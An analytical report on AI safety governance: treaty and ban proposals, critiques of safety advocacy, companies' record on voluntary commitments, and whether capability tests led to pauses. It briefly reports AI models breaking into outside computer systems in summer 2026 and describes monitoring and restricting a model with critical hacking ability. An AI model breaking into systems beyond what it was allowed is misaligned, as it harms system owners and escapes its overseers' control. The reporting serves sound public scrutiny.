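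The draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Inspectors would monitor any training run above 10^22 operations, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. GPT-4 took more than 10^25. The 2023 letter would have let companies keep training models as powerful as GPT-4, but the treaty would forbid a run a tenth of that size. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make small clusters dangerous. Countries could punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facility involved.

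These provisions are severe because MIRI does not assume that states will keep their promises. States want the benefits of AI and fear falling behind, so each needs proof that the others have stopped. China might refuse or cheat, but Tegmark called this problem "overhyped" in 2023, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a superintelligence it could not control. In October 2026, MIRI updated a memo of Chinese statements in favor of global AI governance. Such statements show that talks are possible, but they are easy for a government to make.

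In the July 2026 version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They concede that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective, so waiting for that will is risky.

### The 2025 statement

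On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter text. Hardin's version of the announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories called for a ban on developing it until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Steve Bannon also signed. More than 134,000 people have now signed.

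The pause proposed in 2023 could have ended after six months even if no one had learned how to make AI safe, whereas the ban proposed in 2025 would last until someone had. The ban would also reverse the burden of proof in a company's conditional commitment, which lets work continue until a test shows danger.

Signatories disagreed about what the statement meant. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a ban with conditions for lifting it is also a safety requirement. But they might disagree when someone had to decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. The statement also sets no deadline and doesn't specify who should impose the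 ban, so it can't fail as visibly as the 2023 letter did.

### What might move governments

All these proposals need governments to act, and what worked best in 2023 was sending experts to talk to them. Leicht's February 2025 essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* gives the example of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. After repeated meetings with safety advocates, Sunak founded the UK's AI Safety Institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

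Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that this method has stopped working. In 2023, officials knew that they knew little about AI and wanted someone to explain it, and whoever did could add advice about risk. By 2025, officials had their own opinions and often thought they understood AI better than they did. The experts had also lost their neutrality. An aide could find out with one search which side they had taken on SB 1047, a bitterly contested California bill on AI safety.

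Advocates therefore needed political leverage, which Leicht thought they lacked. Voters told pollsters they liked safety rules but ranked other issues far higher. Republicans saw AI safety as a Democratic cause, and Democrats did little to defend it. The advocates' demands were also too burdensome to pass quietly with support from both parties. Renaming the cause "AI security" would not help, he wrote, unless advocates also dropped some of their demands.

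The account fits the American federal government of early 2025 better than the states. Leicht advised against using political capital on state bills, which he thought would do little about the most powerful AI and would give opponents arguments to use. But California has since passed SB 53, so state law was at least a more promising route than he thought.

Frightened voters or a visible accident might persuade officials if experts can't. MIRI wrote in 2024 that early policy work might prove useful after a "major, but not existential" disaster, and its 2026 summary lists a crisis, a near miss and a surge of public support among the possible triggers for rapid action. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests having policies ready for when an AI incident raises concern.

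It is awkward for safety advocates to rely on an accident to bring about a halt. The accident has to be bad enough to frighten governments but mild enough to leave them able to respond. Worse, safety work that prevents small accidents also removes the warnings that were supposed to lead to the halt.

People may also draw the wrong lesson from accidents, or none at all. Leicht points out in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that near misses rarely make headlines. An attack carried out with AI may look like the work of skilled hackers, and by the time investigators learn otherwise, public attention has moved on. Or the first major AI scandal might concern something like deepfakes, and lawmakers would respond with rules that don't address superintelligence. By the time a more relevant accident happened, the political parties would already have taken sides.

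The summer of 2026 provided a partial test. Models at several companies broke into outside computer systems, and this time AI's part was recognized immediately because the companies had been running the models themselves. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, observes that people had said much the same before without drawing nearly as strong a reaction.

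Fortune (2026) reported that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated the break-ins, though both were also said to be working on more powerful models. OpenAI began training one on August 28, ten days after announcing its slowdown. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" meant to help China. So the companies responded to the accidents and the alarm, in a limited way, before the White House did. Advocates of a halt had expected the reverse, because they had given up on companies and put their hopes in governments. They can fairly reply that nobody died in these break-ins and that MIRI had a much larger disaster in mind.

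### Whether the warnings built the industry

Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that trying to alarm powerful people has already backfired once. Anyone who warns that superintelligence could end the world also has to say that it is possible and immensely powerful. Ambitious listeners may remember only that part and decide to build it.

His evidence is a trail of introductions, money and recruits:

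- **DeepMind:** Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a donor to the organization that became MIRI, and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, a leading donor to AI safety, also invested early.
- **OpenAI:** Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped to found OpenAI months later. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, directed $30 million to it.
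- **Anthropic:** Its founders cited ideas about alignment when they left OpenAI, and soon received $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of a major donor to effective altruism, the charitable movement that paid for much of the field.

Starting in 2015, effective altruists also invited the labs to recruit at their conferences. Leading figures in the movement did not begin to criticize the labs publicly until 2022.

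Landau-Taylor says he saw this coming. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them the head of MIRI, why their campaign would not inspire people to speed up AI. By his account, both agreed that it might, and neither gave a reason to think the benefits would outweigh that harm. His prediction partly held, but he admits he got the mechanism wrong. He had imagined safety researchers racing against foreign projects, when American companies raced each other for profit.

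Powerful AI might have arrived even without the people who worried about it. They were present when these companies began, but the record does not show how much later the technology would have come without them. Other investors might have funded DeepMind. Google's interest in AI did not depend on warnings about superintelligence, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

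Landau-Taylor insists that nobody can forecast technological breakthroughs. If he is right, nobody, including him, can calculate how many years sooner the AI industry arrived because of the warnings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, noticed a similar inconsistency: the essay rejects forecasts about AI but forecasts how long it would take to enhance human intelligence. Landau-Taylor's evidence is better at explaining who leads the industry than when it arrived. Without the warnings, the leading companies might have been founded by people who cared less about safety, or they might have been founded years later. The first possibility counts in favor of the warnings and the second counts against them, and the funding history doesn't show which is more likely.

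The essay also confuses effects with intentions. Landau-Taylor writes that slowing AI down makes sense mainly for people who plan to take power themselves and need more time. But people who sincerely try to slow a technology can end up speeding it up. Good motives don't reduce the acceleration, but the acceleration is weak evidence about what their motives were.

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* also argues against buying time on the grounds that American institutions are getting worse, so a later government would handle AI less well. A reader replied on its Effective Altruism Forum page that dangerous AI would probably do a lot of visible damage before it could wipe out humanity, and that slower progress would give people longer to react and fix their mistakes. This supports delay only if people do react, so the doubts about accidents apply here too.

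Landau-Taylor expects that once the United States government is persuaded that AI matters too much to leave to companies, it will fund AI and direct it toward military purposes. He says the government has done this with every powerful technology it took seriously in the past century. He expects safety researchers to then work for military labs, as they once did for the companies. Trump dismisses the danger, so the government has not been persuaded. But *Foundational Beliefs* (2026) cites the recent conflict between the Department of War and Anthropic as a reason to doubt any strategy that assumes an idealized government, a criticism that can be made of advocates of a halt.

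### Self-policing and capture

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but he notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

Karpf mainly criticizes the plan for embedded evaluators, which Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf argues that those supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose ruinous fines. Without that backing, he expects money to undermine the evaluators' independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He thinks an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for one. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, he argues, the money will have to come from people who have also invested in Anthropic.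 He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

He may underrate people who choose nonprofit work knowing what it pays. Still, his forecast is easy to check by counting how many evaluators move to the companies they assessed.

The companies also face a wider accusation of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said their models were dangerous and needed regulation. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators thought the companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight before their stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of extinction distracted from harm AI already does, such as its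 use in killing people in war. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause.

Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* makes a cruder version of the charge, arguing that frightening talk is advertising because saying a product might end the world makes it sound impressive.

People who make these accusations want very different things. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and wants less regulation. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue that even the European Union's AI Act puts growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare, so they want rules less friendly to business. Karpf thinks Anthropic supports only regulation that gives it an advantage over its rivals.

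Karpf's evidence is that Anthropic wants governments to require the tests and audits it already carries out. But the race to the top is supposed to work that way too, so this behavior fits both theories. To tell them apart, one would have to look at rules that burden the leading company more than its rivals, such as a limit on the size of the largest training runs. A company that was only seeking an advantage would oppose such a rule or try to weaken it.

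### The critics' predictions

The critics set almost no deadlines apart from the six months in the 2023 letter. The other entries in the last column give the point after which inaction would count against the prediction.

| Whose prediction | Who will act | What they will do | Under what condition | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Frontier companies | Pause and agree on shared safety rules | All their rivals publicly commit to the same pause | Within six months |
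| Tegmark | Lawmakers | Set standards that force some companies to pause | Most voters want AI slowed | Before AI matches human abilities |
| MIRI | The US and Chinese governments | Agree to halt frontier development | Their leaders publicly accept that superintelligence could kill everyone | Before anyone builds it |
| MIRI | The same governments | Put binding limits on training | AI causes a major disaster that humanity survives | While the alarm lasts |
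| Leicht | US federal officials | Reject the advice of safety experts | Advocates keep their 2023 agenda under any name | From 2025 onward |
| Landau-Taylor | The US government | Fund and direct AI research for military use | It decides that AI is too important to leave to companies | Within a few years of deciding |
| Karpf | Embedded evaluators | Join the companies they assess, or fail to influence them | No law gives them power | Within a few years of starting |
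| Critics who allege capture | Frontier companies | Support rules they already meet and resist rules that would cost them most | Lawmakers propose binding rules | Before the vote |

MIRI and Landau-Taylor both think that an American government convinced of the power of superintelligence would take drastic action, but MIRI expects it to stop the research and Landau-Taylor expects it to take the research over. A government could do some of each, for instance by banning private training runs while the military carried out its own. Checking whether the total amount of frontier training fell would show who was right.

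## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

Much of the critics' case rests on the expectation that a company will drop a promise once it becomes hard to keep. Companies have made enough promises since 2023 to test this. Some were easy to keep, such as publishing a document by a certain date, while others would have cost a great deal of money or given someone the power to overrule the chief executive.

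### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, guard their model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made audio and images, report what their models can and cannot do, study harm to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

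The White House made no arrangement for checking whether companies kept their commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. The promise to guard model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a program for detecting insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

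The companies scored 53.3 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cutoff.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the first group's extra two months probably don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. If so, a company with a high score is doing what it promised, but it may not have changed its conduct because of the promise.

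The companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17 percent and its results section gives 22.9 percent, but security ranks last with either figure. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets a zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

A zero for weight security means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the weights are easy to steal. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defenses in detail. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three security measures, so the companies that published nothing could probably have said more.

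The method can also overstate compliance. The companies averaged 92.2 percent on labeling AI-made content, partly because companies that make no audio or image models pass automatically. The eight that do averaged 83.9 percent. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

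Companies rated their own compliance even more favorably. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program without saying whether the program covered its AI.

### The Seoul commitments

The promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to judge because they had a deadline. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks. They included OpenAI, Google, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

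According to the law firm Freshfields, each company's framework would set out the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies were to publish these thresholds before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the sixteen companies had publicly failed to fulfill at least one part of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. In March, METR counted twelve published frameworks, including two from companies outside the original sixteen, Magic and Nvidia, so ten of the sixteen had published one by then. At least six of those ten must have published on time, since The Midas Project found that six companies had fulfilled every part of the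 promise.

Almost none of the companies that lacked a safety policy have published one since. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed twelve companies with published policies. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center in Abu Dhabi, had published nothing. IBM had only summarized its existing rules for AI, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Of the four companies that signed later, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax had not.

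xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in February 2025 and said it would revise it within three months, but the new version did not appear until August. By then xAI was also promising less. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" throughout. In February it had committed to letting outsiders test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In August it dropped the first commitment and said only that it "may notify" law enforcement. A count of published frameworks treats this as progress.

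The documents also left out much of what a reader would need to hold a company to its word. The Seoul promise depended on defining intolerable risk, one of the things the frameworks did worst. Most frameworks dealt with familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified, and the other three scored 10 percent at most. An early version of OpenAI's framework had set up a team effort to look for such dangers, but OpenAI later removed that effort. Most companies addressed the risk of losing control of a model by describing research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

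### Late and missing safety reports

A company has to publish a framework only once, but it has to report on safety each time it releases an important model, and several companies have published these reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a short document on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

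Sixty British members of parliament signed an open letter that August accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them. It had called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, so the dispute was partly about whether the promises covered experimental releases. But anyone could already use the model, and calling it experimental did not reduce any risks it posed.

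OpenAI's explanation raises a similar problem. Wang and colleagues note that the July 2023 version of the White House commitments covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this exempts a company from all reporting if its best model is always slightly behind its rival's. The September version fixed this by comparing each new model with the company's own best one. But it still exempts a cheaper model that is slightly weaker than the company's best, even if far more people use it.

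A report published on the day a model is released can still come after the company's own staff have started using the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may be no better.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

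In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI said it would dedicate to this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AI researchers need computing power for almost every large experiment, and companies would otherwise use it for their products, so the promise was costly. It was also unusual in specifying an amount.

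The team lasted less than a year. Six people familiar with its work said it never received anything close to the promised amount (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). It had to compete for computing power in the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

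Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike said he had disagreed for "quite some time" with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities (Fortune, 2024). He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years with most of the total in the fourth. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the team would get 20 units in its first year under the first reading, 5 under the second, and 1 or 2 under the third. OpenAI's total was also growing. If it had reached 400 units, the 5 units a year under the second reading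 would be just over 1 percent of it.

daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarizes a later investigation by the New Yorker that put the team's share of computing power at 1 to 2 percent, which appears to break OpenAI's promise of 20 percent. OpenAI could defend itself by saying that it was saving most of the computing power for the fourth year, but by disbanding the team, it made sure that the team would never receive it.

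In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told a group of US senators that it was still upholding the commitment, which it now described as covering AI safety in general. The original announcement had mentioned the computing power and the new Superalignment team in the same sentence, and people close to OpenAI had understood the promise to be for that team. Under that reading, OpenAI broke the promise. OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise as it now describes it, and outsiders have no figures with which to check it.

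Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage got worse after a fight over control of the company in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. If that is right, OpenAI was already failing to keep the promise while Sutskever, one of its co-founders, was responsible for the team.

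### OpenAI's board

The November fight tested a different safeguard, the nonprofit board's control of OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, it left the nonprofit's board in charge. The directors had a duty to put OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity before investors' profits. The safeguard depended on the board overruling commercial interests if they conflicted with the mission, and on its decision holding.

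On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, a director, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and Sutskever and several other directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

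OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the company carry on without him. The staff could leave, and many owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed. Even a board that answers to a mission needs labor and computing power, and the people who supplied both sided with Altman.

The board's stated reason for acting against the chief executive was a lack of candor, not a failed safety test. Its failure to remove a chief executive it did not trust therefore did not test whether it would halt a dangerous model. The two are related, though, because directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know. The New Yorker investigation also found, according to daily.dev's summary, that board members considered the internal safety reviews of GPT-4 incomplete.

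OpenAI cut off another source of information, its departing employees. Kahn writes that people leaving the company had to sign an agreement not to criticize it, or lose shares they had already earned. After journalists revealed this in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it and would fix it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. Former employees and others objected, the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept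 the power to appoint the corporation's directors and received about a quarter of its shares. OpenAI also removed the limit on how much investors could earn.

The formal powers of OpenAI's board over safety still appear strong. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 90 percent for board oversight, the joint highest score, because a committee of directors can review safety decisions and the board can reverse them. But OpenAI's leaders may overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the staff group that advises on these decisions, so the last check is a vote of the board. In 2023 the board voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was reinstated five days later.

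### The July 2026 index

The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, organized it under 37 indicators in six areas, and gave it to seven outside experts. Five of the nine companies also answered the institute's survey. The experts graded each company in the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. On its scale, 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

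| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
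| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

Every company did worse on existential safety than on sharing information. Existential safety here means a company's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Mistral and Z.ai still had no safety framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic replaced its promise with a commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival does not follow similar ones. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its pause commitments and that Meta had also retreated.

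Another reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It is hard to know how much Anthropic influenced the other companies. OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise, so OpenAI can't have been following Anthropic's example when it added that clause.

The institute has an interest in the result, because bad grades support its case for binding law. It campaigned for a pause in 2023 and for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, and when it released an earlier edition of the index, Tegmark said that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that binding law was the only solution. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of them share its worries about advanced AI.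 One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose staff member Nathan Calvin publicly challenged Amodei.

Two of the indicators also concern the institute itself: whether a company answered its survey, and whether the company endorsed its 2025 statement on superintelligence. Both belong to information sharing, which has ten indicators and makes up a sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer weighted the ten equally, these two would account for about 3 percent of the total, or at most 0.14 points. That is far too little to explain Anthropic's 2.33-point lead over Mistral, but it could easily explain why Z.ai, which answered the survey, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which did not.

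Mistral objected on more basic grounds, telling Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their model weights, because they let customers add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's framework. The evidence is stronger for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose changes the institute describes, than for Meta, which it says little about. The institute stopped collecting evidence in early June, so the index doesn't cover how the companies behaved after that summer's break-ins.

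### Which promises held best

If companies mainly keep promises that are cheap and easy to check, they should score higher on the White House commitments that fit that description. For each commitment, the table gives the number of companies for which Wang and colleagues found public evidence of compliance and a rough estimate of the cost.

| Promise | Companies, out of 16 | Likely cost | Can outsiders check it? |
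|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what the model can do | 16 | Low | Yes |
| Join a forum for sharing safety practices | 16 | Low | Yes |
| List uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 | Low | Yes |
| Have staff test the model for dangers | 7 | Moderate | Only if the company reports it |
| Publish safety evaluations | 5 | Moderate | Yes |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 | Moderate | Partly |
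| Test for every danger the White House named | 2 | High | Only if the company reports it |

The pattern fits, but part of it comes from the method, because counting only published evidence favors promises to publish things. The fairest comparison is between promises that are equally easy to check, such as two promises to publish. All sixteen companies published descriptions of what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. The extra work probably explains some of this difference, since a company has to run an evaluation before it can publish one. But describing what a model can do also helps to sell it, while an evaluation may reveal something embarrassing.

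A promise to reward people who report flaws costs little to keep by these companies' standards, and it is easy to check because the rewards only work if they are advertised. Yet eight of the sixteen companies, including Apple, IBM and Nvidia, had no qualifying program.

Some companies have also kept promises that took substantial work. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready when it needed them in 2025, and they took far more work than publishing a framework. But the safeguards let Anthropic release its model, which a pause would have prevented. Companies seem more willing to put resources into safety when they can keep building and selling, which would also help explain why four of them weakened their promises to pause in particular.

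A company can also make a promise easily when it is unlikely ever to have to act on it. On 16 of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used, a company outside the leading five scored best. For example, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, made the strongest commitment to outside audits. G42 may be more careful than the leaders, but a company that isn't building the most dangerous models can promise strict limits without expecting to reach them.

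Making a commitment easy to check helps only if someone acts on the result. Mistral has not published a safety framework, which takes a few minutes to confirm. Watchdogs have pointed this out since February 2025, but the main penalty so far has been a series of low grades.

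## Whether capability evaluations led to pauses

A safety framework reduces risk only if a bad test result changes what the company does. Some AI safety researchers have argued that no evaluation had ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model's release. They worried that companies without strict limits would use testing mainly to look responsible.

By the summer of 2025, capability evaluations had led companies to add safeguards to models or limit who could use them. By the end of September 2026, there were also cases in which evaluations had led companies to postpone a release or not release a model at all. It is harder to say how much the companies' written rules influenced these decisions.

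### Biology in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it was using for the first time. Its policy required them for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic said it had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not for Opus 4. It had not found that the model could give such help, and it applied the safeguards as a precaution while it kept studying the question. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could release the model with them, and it announced no delay.

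OpenAI did nearly the same two months later. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI may not release such a model until it has strong enough security and safeguards against misuse. In June 2025, the company warned that its models were getting close to that level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) recounts that in July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user, with a High rating. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice this much, but chose to act as if it could.

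Both companies added protections to a product because of what their tests showed or failed to show. Neither announced that it had to delay a release until the protections were ready, so these cases are only weak evidence about whether either company would.

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of a model whose weights anyone could download, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). Sam Altman said the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because it could not take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the model on August 5, less than four weeks later. The delay came from the time needed for testing, and OpenAI did not report a bad result.

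### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic's next major decision was to hold back its Mythos models because of their hacking ability. Selected organizations received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on June 9, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

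The delay lasted two months counting from April, or about four counting from February, when Anthropic first had a model of this kind. It was the longest delay described here. As far as public documents show, no threshold required it, since the formal thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerned weapons and automated AI research, not hacking. Amodei later listed the delay among the costly choices that set Anthropic apart, which suggests that the company was not just following a rule.

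About a week after Anthropic gave out Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered vetted customers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests for defensive security work. OpenAI was probably not copying Anthropic, because its vetting program had started in February, according to the technology news site Parameter.

### Astra

OpenAI's Astra is a better test of conditional commitments, because OpenAI had written down beforehand what it would do. OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called "Critical". In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a broad goal.

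OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. This duty is weaker than it sounds, because a company can specify a standard much faster than it can meet one. OpenAI must also have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the model's risk during development, whether or not it plans a release.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. It also began to monitor every use in which Astra acted through tools, including during training.

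OpenAI has not published how much work it paused. It wrote on August 18 that some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the new requirements, while a "significant number" of workloads were still waiting. It was moving safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. The monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it made a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened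 browser and a hardened operating system, and it got through the defenses of both.

Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited group of organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers would get it "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

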